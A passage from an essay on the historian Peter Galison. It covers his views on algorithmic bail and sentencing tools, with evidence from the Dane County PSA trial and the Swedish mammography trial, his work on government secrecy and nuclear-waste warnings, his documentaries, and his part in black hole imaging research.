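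Grove and Meehl treat the formal, mechanical method as the basis of science since Galileo. Galison replies that scientists adopted mechanical objectivity as an ideal only in the nineteenth century, and in the twentieth they found that it was often not enough. Astronomers who classified stars by their spectra and physicists who sorted particle tracks needed trained people because the available procedures did worse. So a court that replaces judgment with a procedure is not simply becoming more scientific.

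Galison then discusses how some companies treat their sentencing software as a trade secret. A defendant may get ten years where another gets five for the same crime, and the defense can't find out why. He cites the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler on how much this damages a fair defense, and he compares the secrecy to an episode in physics. Shortly after the Second World War, Kodak and Ilford perfected a photographic film that could record the tracks of elementary particles. Physicists were delighted until the companies refused to tell them what was in it. They could use the film, but they could never be fully confident that they understood the processes they were recording.

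A hidden formula may also use race without naming it, since in a segregated city an address can indicate a person's race. In the Edge talk, Galison gave the example of a formula that assigns longer sentences to people who live above 125th Street in Manhattan.

Galison ends the chapter by arguing that science does not discard judgment as it becomes more objective, and that mechanical objectivity is one virtue competing with others. He thinks the sacrifices that algorithms require are sometimes worthwhile but would sometimes be devastating for a just society.

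### Do formulas predict better than experts?

An algorist could accept all of Galison's history and still disagree with him about judges. Astronomers once sorted stars better than any procedure, but that doesn't show that judges predict crime better than a formula. The 136 studies are much more relevant to that question. Their count includes ties, but a tie also favors the formula if it is cheaper and more consistent.

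Galison's own examples make the problem worse. He says that people classified stars by eye long before anyone could do it with an algorithm, which implies that someone eventually could. Students learning to read electroencephalograms could also compare their answers with a teacher's, but a judge who keeps someone in jail never learns what that person would have done outside. It therefore isn't obvious that judges get the training in prediction that trained judgment requires.

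Researchers tested the score from Milgram's project, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court received the score in a random half of first hearings. The judge could release people on their signature or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

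A judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, and requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because chance decided which hearings had the score, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. Each of these people gets either a correct release or unnecessary bail, so

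change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

If correct releases make up 60% of cases without the score and 62% with it, unnecessary bail must have fallen by two percentage points, even though nobody knows how common it was to begin with.

In Dane County, the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed the PSA's recommendations. In the hearings without the score, the judge required cash bail in 25% of cases and the PSA would have recommended it in 36%, according to the counts in a 2024 version of the study by Ben-Michael and colleagues. In 195 of these 943 cases, the judge released someone for whom the PSA would have recommended bail, so the researchers could see how that person behaved. Where the judge required bail and the PSA would not have, they could only work out a best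 and a worst case.

Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have produced more unnecessary bail. For new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge did better than the PSA if unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower weights the data were inconclusive, and the PSA did not do better than the judge at any weight they tried. They also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, which did worse than the judge. That result may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

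The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers what happened afterwards. Of the people whose hearings had the score, 28% were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score did change some decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released on a signature fell from 58% to 45%. Griffin and colleagues think the PSA probably wasn't good at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County. They also estimate that bail changes the behavior of only about 5% of people, in which case even a perfect prediction would have helped very little.

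These results count against Milgram's tool but only partly support Galison's view. The judge beat only a weak formula, in one county, and a better formula might do better than the judge. The judge also showed little sign of special skill at knowing when to overrule the score. A newer trial in Utah, described in *Triage Score* (2026), could be a harder test for judges because they decide from paper files without a live hearing. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, finds that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far.

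An algorithm has done much better in medical imaging, which is closer to Galison's historical cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

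The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors find before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI could be at most 20% worse, and the top of the interval is just inside that limit. The trial therefore shows that screening with AI was about as safe or better, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms among healthy women. The radiologists also had fewer images to read.

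The Swedish trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, whereas Grove and Meehl compared formulas with people. The trial is strong evidence against the view that experts should work without algorithms, but Galison doesn't hold that view. It doesn't show that the algorithm could replace radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram.

### Secrecy and fairness

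Galison's case rests on concerns about secrecy and fairness as well as accuracy. A formula could predict better than any judge and still be secret or put an unfair burden on one group.

His point about trade secrets applies poorly to the PSA but is much stronger against proprietary sentencing software. Researchers know the PSA's inputs, which Ben-Michael and colleagues count as a person's age and nine facts about criminal history. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to produce a recommendation. The chapter moves from Milgram's tool to the proprietary software without saying much about this difference.

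The point about race applies better. The PSA does not use race, but a criminal record also reflects whom the police arrest. In the Dane County data, following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail overall, especially for non-white arrestees. Giving the score to the judge did not have this effect. The county had begun looking into risk scores partly because of concerns about racial disparities, but the final report found no change in its measures of racial fairness.

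In the 2019 talk, Galison distinguished deliberate secrecy from the problem of systems too complicated for anyone to explain. His example was galaxy classification. Astronomers had more pictures than they could sort, so they recruited hundreds of thousands of volunteers and later trained neural networks to do it. The networks' classifications matched the experts' for the galaxies that experts had checked, but nobody could explain how the networks produced them. Galison doesn't mind this when a website recommends a movie, but he doubts that even excellent predictions would be enough in science, because scientists also want to understand.

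The computer scientist Danny Hillis objected that people aren't transparent either. When asked why they made a decision, he said, people make up a story that often has nothing to do with the real cause. Galison agreed, and answered only that you can sometimes get further with a person, or at least hope to. Hillis thought there was more hope of building AI that people can understand. Galison could have given a better answer about courts. A judge's stated reasons may not be the true cause of a decision, but a lawyer can still challenge them on appeal, while a secret formula gives the lawyer nothing to challenge.

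### Views on AI since 2024

In 2024 Galison co-chaired *Artificial Intelligence*, a Seven Pines Symposium meeting of physicists, philosophers and computer scientists. They discussed whether scientists who rely on AI can still reach the kind of understanding that theorists have traditionally wanted.

Galison's most critical statement is *AI Has No Judgment* (Galison, 2025), a lecture he gave on June 28, 2025, at the Einstein Forum in Potsdam. In the abstract, he argues that AI is gradually changing what people mean by judgment and removing its "scope, ethics, and affect". He is less concerned here with whether people or AI predict better. People train AI to make judgments, and he thinks that repeatedly working with it trains them to expect less of their own. His examples are bail, MRI scans and collateral damage estimation, in which military planners estimate how much harm an attack would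 do to civilians. He names these cases in the abstract but doesn't explain there how he argues from them.

The Dane County trial gives a little evidence on the other side. The judge still went against the PSA's recommendation in about a quarter of cases when it was available, compared with 30% when the judge couldn't see it, a small shift toward the algorithm. But the trial measured decisions over two and a half years, and Galison is talking about a slow change in what people think judgment is, which could happen even while they keep overruling the algorithm.

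He is more positive about AI in research. *The Impact of AI* (Galison and Lo, 2026), his conversation with the financial economist Andrew Lo, appeared in Harvard Data Science Review. In an interview with Shells and Pebbles the same year, Galison called AI "both troubling and extraordinarily exciting for the growth of science". In 2019, he had told the Edge audience that AI might come to help scientists understand the world in several ways, alongside equations and physical models.

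## Documentary films and research on black holes

Galison has made four documentaries. In *Peter Galison Interviewed by B. R. Cohen* (2013), Galison said that film is his way of thinking about political and moral questions in the context of science. Three cover subjects he has also written about: the hydrogen bomb, government secrecy and nuclear waste. The fourth follows people who study black holes.

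### The hydrogen bomb in print and on film

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb fuses light ones, and in the 1940s physicists expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Accounts of the American debate usually had two fixed camps, with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, against the bomb and the physicist Edward Teller for it. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, show that most of the main figures changed sides, often more than once. They divide the history into five periods, which make the changes look much less erratic:

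| Period | What had changed | Oppenheimer | Enrico Fermi | Hans Bethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 to August 1945 | War work on nuclear weapons | For | For | No objection |
| August 1945 to early 1947 | Hiroshima; hopes for international control | Against | Against | No objection |
| Early 1947 to August 1949 | Talks on control fail; the Cold War worsens | Reluctantly for | For | No objection |
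| August 1949 to 1951 | First Soviet atomic bomb | Against | Against, unless the Soviets built one | Against |
| From 1951 | Korean War; a workable design | Accepts it | Works on it | Works on it |

During the war, none of these physicists drew a moral line between the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb. After Hiroshima, a government panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi advised against the hydrogen bomb. Arthur Compton, another member, wrote that they "should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with it. The physicists' views changed one last time, partly for technical reasons. The early design needed temperatures of hundreds of millions of degrees, and the fuel lost heat too quickly. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress and ignite a separate supply of fuel. Bethe now thought that the bomb was certain to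 work and that the United States had to get it before the Soviet Union did.

The debate over the hydrogen bomb was fiercest in late 1949. Fermi and Isidor Rabi argued that a weapon this large could only destroy whole cities, which brought it close to genocide. Senator Brien McMahon asked why it mattered whether people died from fifty atomic bombs or one hydrogen bomb. The physicist Lee DuBridge answered that if atomic bombs were bad, there was no reason to make things worse. McMahon's question was especially awkward for Oppenheimer, who supported more and better atomic bombs but opposed the hydrogen bomb.

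The five periods better explain when physicists changed their minds than which side they took. The Soviet test turned Oppenheimer against the hydrogen bomb, but it led Ernest Lawrence, who had opposed the bomb in 1945, to campaign for it. Teller supported it throughout. The physicists' views may not have mattered much. Galison and Bernstein conclude that scientists, not the military or industry, kept the idea alive, but that scientists on neither side swayed President Truman and his secretary of state when they decided to go ahead.

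Galison and the documentary-maker Pamela Hogan started filming people from the H-bomb project in 1988 because he thought it was the last chance to film many of them. *Ultimate Weapon: The H-Bomb Dilemma* came out on the History Channel in August 2000. Galison sometimes joked that the film took longer to make than the bomb, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Early Days of the H-bomb* (2001). More than 30 people speak in the film, which also draws on 44 rolls of newly declassified footage (Galison and Hogan, 2000). Teller is one of the most forceful speakers. Oppenheimer had died in 1967, so Galison used Oppenheimer's papers and other interviews to present his side. Galison wanted viewers to have enough information to form their own opinions.

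He also tried to make a film organized by historical period, like the article, with the article's chapters and subsections as acts. He told Shells and Pebbles that it was unwatchable. A reader can go back to check which period a meeting belongs to, or skip a dull part, but once a film loses its viewers, it can't get them back. A writer can also give three examples or move to another continent in half a sentence, whereas Galison says a film has to show one thing.

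Film is better than writing at showing several things at once, such as a face, a tone of voice, the size of an object and another person's reaction. In *Ultimate Weapon*, the physicist Robert Krohn laughs as he remembers asking Teller to sign the patent application for the bomb. Teller refused because Ulam's name was already on it. A writer can report this story but can't reproduce Krohn's laugh. Still, Galison gave up a lot by dropping the periods, since they were the article's main argument.

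### Secrecy

Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, estimates how much knowledge the US government classifies. He starts with the Library of Congress, which has about 500 miles of shelves. At 15 million pages per mile, that makes 7.5 billion pages. Nobody knows the total on the secret side, so he works from the number of times officials classified something in 2001:

33 million classifications × 10 pages each = 330 million pages

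Harvard's libraries added about 220,000 volumes that year, or roughly 60 million pages, and other very large libraries grew at a similar rate. The secret collection was growing more than five times as fast. Twenty-five years at the 2001 rate would produce about 8 billion secret pages, or 4 billion if the rate had risen steadily from zero. Galison also notes that about four million Americans held security clearances, eight times the number of college professors. He concludes that the classified world is five to ten times larger than the open literature in libraries, whether measured by growth, holdings or people.

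His own figures don't support this for holdings, because 8 billion pages is only slightly more than 7.5 billion. His second estimate of holdings, based on cost, doesn't work as printed. The government spent $5.5 billion a year on keeping documents secure, and the Department of Energy spent about $0.30 per document. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 18 billion documents, but Galison gets 7.5 billion pages.

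The growth figure also depends heavily on the assumed length of a document. Galison uses 10 pages, based on a 1996 Department of Energy study. A 1994 commission had estimated 3, which would reduce the yearly total to about 100 million pages, less than twice what Harvard added. More than 99% of the classifications in 2001 were "derivative", meaning they reused information that was already secret. Many of these pages must repeat each other, so the page count exaggerates the amount of secret knowledge. Galison is probably right that the secret world is enormous, but "five to ten times" is too precise.

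The rest of the essay holds up better. Galison calls classification an "antiepistemology". Epistemology studies how people can gain and secure knowledge, while classifiers try to work out how to prevent that. News of a troop movement is easy to hide because it is short and soon out of date. Nuclear physics is much harder to hide, because anyone with enough skill and equipment can work it out, and one fact leads to others. Until 1955 the government even kept the price of highly enriched uranium secret, presumably because it revealed something about how the material was made.

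Officials who classify information can hide a whole field, but this is expensive and holds up industry and their own researchers. If they instead classify only the critical facts, one by one, people can often reconstruct what is missing. Galison compares this second approach to making a picture unreadable by removing single pixels. He thinks the choice between the two is political, and he doubts that the document-sorting software the government was already trying to develop with AI could make it.

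*Secrecy* (2008), which he directed with the Harvard filmmaker Robb Moss, starts from the conflict between safety and democratic debate. Its main legal case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). After a B-29 crashed, the Air Force refused to show a court the accident report, and the Supreme Court allowed this without reading it. The report turned out to describe bad maintenance and flying errors but no real secrets. The government still uses the ruling to keep cases out of court. The film also covers Khalid El-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA seized and tortured because he had the same last name as a suspect, and the successful challenge to President Bush's military trials at Guantánamo.

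The film also presents a serious case for secrecy. An intelligence officer says that a newspaper leak deprived the United States of information that could have prevented the 1983 bombing in Beirut, which killed 241 soldiers. In *Secret, but Safe?*, Galison told Tryba that he and Moss did the opposite of ambush journalism by asking each person for the best example of their own view.

Galison and Moss's documentary is about secrecy, which is hard to film. They interviewed people on a closed soundstage in front of projected images, and the animator Ruth Lingford drew what nobody could photograph. They used no narrator because Moss didn't want the film to be a lecture, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Exploring the shadows* (2008). Sundance chose the film from more than 950 entries as one of 16 in its documentary competition, and it won prizes in Boston and Newport.

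Critics liked the fairness of *Secrecy* more than its depth. In a three-star review for The Harvard Crimson, McAuley praises the film for not favoring any one view but finds the interviews too general. The Shared Darkness review is harsher, calling the structure messy and the animation padding. These complaints fit Galison's own account of what film does badly. He ended up asking what a secret is, an abstract question that the essay answers much more clearly than the film.

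### Containment

*Containment* (2015), also with Moss, is about warning people 10,000 years from now. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico stores radioactive waste from weapons production in caverns deep in a bed of salt. Before it could open, the government had to plan markers that would stop people from digging there by accident. Even 10,000 years is short for this waste. Plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the share left after 10,000 years is

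2^(−10,000/24,000) ≈ 0.75

The government asked futurists why anyone might dig at the site. In their scenarios, robots dig up the waste, looters break in, and a train tunnel from Houston to Los Angeles runs through the site. The film shows these scenarios as graphic-novel scenes by the artist Peter Kuper. In Galison's favorite, which the film barely uses, a cult of historians of science who reject absolute truth releases the waste while looking for lost scrolls. The futurists named the cult the "Markuhnians", partly after Thomas Kuhn.

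Other experts designed the markers. Their best-known proposal is a field of giant stone spikes, meant to frighten people who can't read any present language. Moss prefers a theme park with a character called Nickey Nuke, which would pass on the warning by entertaining families for 10,000 years. The panel's official report, Trauth's *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion*, more soberly recommends truthful messages in several forms, from pictures to scientific diagrams, and materials that nobody would want to steal and reuse.

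These aims conflict. A monument impressive enough to last may also make people curious about what is under it. A frightening shape doesn't explain what the danger is, and a written message can do so only while someone can read it. Nobody can test these warnings over the period that matters. The film's best evidence that a warning can outlast its makers is a stone in Aneyoshi, Japan, inscribed with an instruction never to build below it because of tsunamis. But the people who live near that stone share a language with its makers and know what a tsunami is, while people who dig at WIPP may not know the language of the warning or understand the danger it describes.

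Galison and Moss also filmed at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where 51 underground tanks hold tens of millions of gallons of waste, and around the Fukushima nuclear plant after its 2011 meltdowns. A man near Fukushima had gone back to his abandoned home about 200 times. Galison thinks people find it hard to debate nuclear waste when it is only a phrase to them, and easier once they can picture sludge as thick as peanut butter in a leaking tank.

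Independent Lens' *Containment Filmmakers Go into the Future to Read the Warning Signs* (2017) reports that Peter Keough of the Boston Globe praised the "startling documentary footage" in *Containment*, which PBS broadcast in January 2017. Moss said in Walker Art Center's *"Unseeable" Cinema* that the film works like the warning markers and will probably fail for similar reasons. Galison, by contrast, said in Harvard Gazette's *In 10,000 years, we'll know how it ends* (2015) that he found it deeply hopeful that people had to think 400 generations ahead. His view may be too generous, since the government needed a marker plan to open the site.

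### The Black Hole Initiative and the first image

While working on *Containment*, Galison also helped the South African artist William Kentridge make *The Refusal of Time* (2012), an installation that moves from Newton's absolute time to Einstein's relative time and then to time near a black hole. In 2015 he and others at Harvard began planning a center where astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, historians and philosophers could study black holes together. The center, called the Black Hole Initiative, opened in 2016. Its members study the same subject with different methods, much like the groups in Galison's trading zones.

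Much of the work on the first black hole image took place there. The EHT collaboration wanted to see the black hole at the center of the galaxy M87. The black hole's ring of light is only about 42 microarcseconds across, roughly the size an orange on the Moon would appear from Earth. The smallest detail a telescope can make out is about λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the telescope's width. At a wavelength of 1.3 millimeters, seeing the ring requires D to be almost the width of the Earth. The EHT therefore combined telescopes in Chile, Hawaii, Arizona, Mexico and Spain, so D became the distance between them.

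Each pair of telescopes measures one number,

V(u,v) = ∬ I(x,y) e^(−2πi(ux+vy)) dx dy

where I is the brightness at each point of the sky and (u,v) is the separation of the two telescopes, counted in wavelengths, as seen from the black hole. V gives the strength and position of one pattern of stripes in the picture. Telescopes far apart pick up narrow stripes, and telescopes close together pick up broad ones. As the Earth turns, each pair's separation changes and yields more values. If astronomers had V for every separation, they could calculate the picture exactly. With five sites they had only a few thin arcs of values, and infinitely many pictures fit the data.

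To choose one, they had to add assumptions, for instance that brightness is never negative and that the picture is fairly smooth. Most of them also expected a ring, because general relativity predicts one. In 2018 the collaboration divided its imaging group into four teams, which worked for seven weeks without seeing each other's pictures. Two teams used an older method that builds up an image from bright points. The others had software search for images that fit both the data and the assumptions. All four got a ring that was brighter at the bottom.

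Separating the four teams kept one team's early picture from influencing the others, but it couldn't remove an expectation they all shared. The astronomers dealt with that better in the next step, when they made artificial data from known shapes, including a disk without a hole, and kept only the software settings that recovered each shape correctly. They used trained judgment to choose the methods and test shapes, and something close to mechanical objectivity to run the tests.

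More than 200 people produced the published image. Galison was in the imaging group, but his biography in the American Institute of Physics lecture announcement, *History, Philosophy, and Culture of Black Holes in the Midst* (2025), describes his work on black holes mainly as helping to lead the Initiative. It does not credit him with any particular algorithm or measurement. He and his colleagues also set up an official working group on history, philosophy and culture as part of planning the next generation of the EHT. The group studies, among other things, how to choose telescope sites responsibly.

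His film *Black Holes: The Edge of All We Know* (2020) follows the EHT astronomers and a group of theorists, including Stephen Hawking, trying to work out what happens to information that falls into a black hole. Galison wanted to film the work in progress and convey the mystery of black holes through it. He could film scientists while they were still unsure of the result, whereas in *How Experiments End* he had to reconstruct such uncertainty from documents and memories. But he was also a member of the collaboration he was filming, so the film isn't an outsider's account.

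### The photon ring and the Black Hole Explorer

Most of the light in the M87 image comes fairly directly from hot gas, but some travels at least half a turn around the black hole before it escapes, forming a thin, sharp circle called the photon ring. This circle consists of many rings, one inside another. Around a black hole that doesn't rotate, each extra half turn the light travels makes a ring about e^π, or 23, times thinner. The shape of the thinnest rings depends almost entirely on the black hole's mass and spin and the angle of view. Astronomers understand the gas much less well, so measuring the photon ring would be a cleaner way to test general relativity and find the spin.

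The EHT's picture is too blurred to separate the photon ring from the gas. In 2020 the astrophysicist Michael Johnson and a large group of co-authors, including Galison, showed that astronomers could measure the ring without making a full picture. When two telescopes are very far apart, the signal from the broad glow of the gas fades, but the signal from the thin ring remains. That signal gets stronger and weaker at regular intervals as the separation grows, and astronomers can calculate the ring's diameter from the interval. For a ring as wide as the one in M87, observed at a wavelength of one millimeter, the interval would be about 4,900 kilometers.

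The Black Hole Explorer would combine a radio telescope on a satellite with telescopes on the ground, placing them farther apart than is possible on Earth. At a separation of 30,000 kilometers and the same wavelength, they could detect details of about 7 microarcseconds, compared with roughly 25 for the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) in 2017. In May 2025 the project was still a proposal, intended for NASA's Small Explorer program of relatively cheap missions. Galison is its science lead, a more specific role than any his biographies give him in the EHT.
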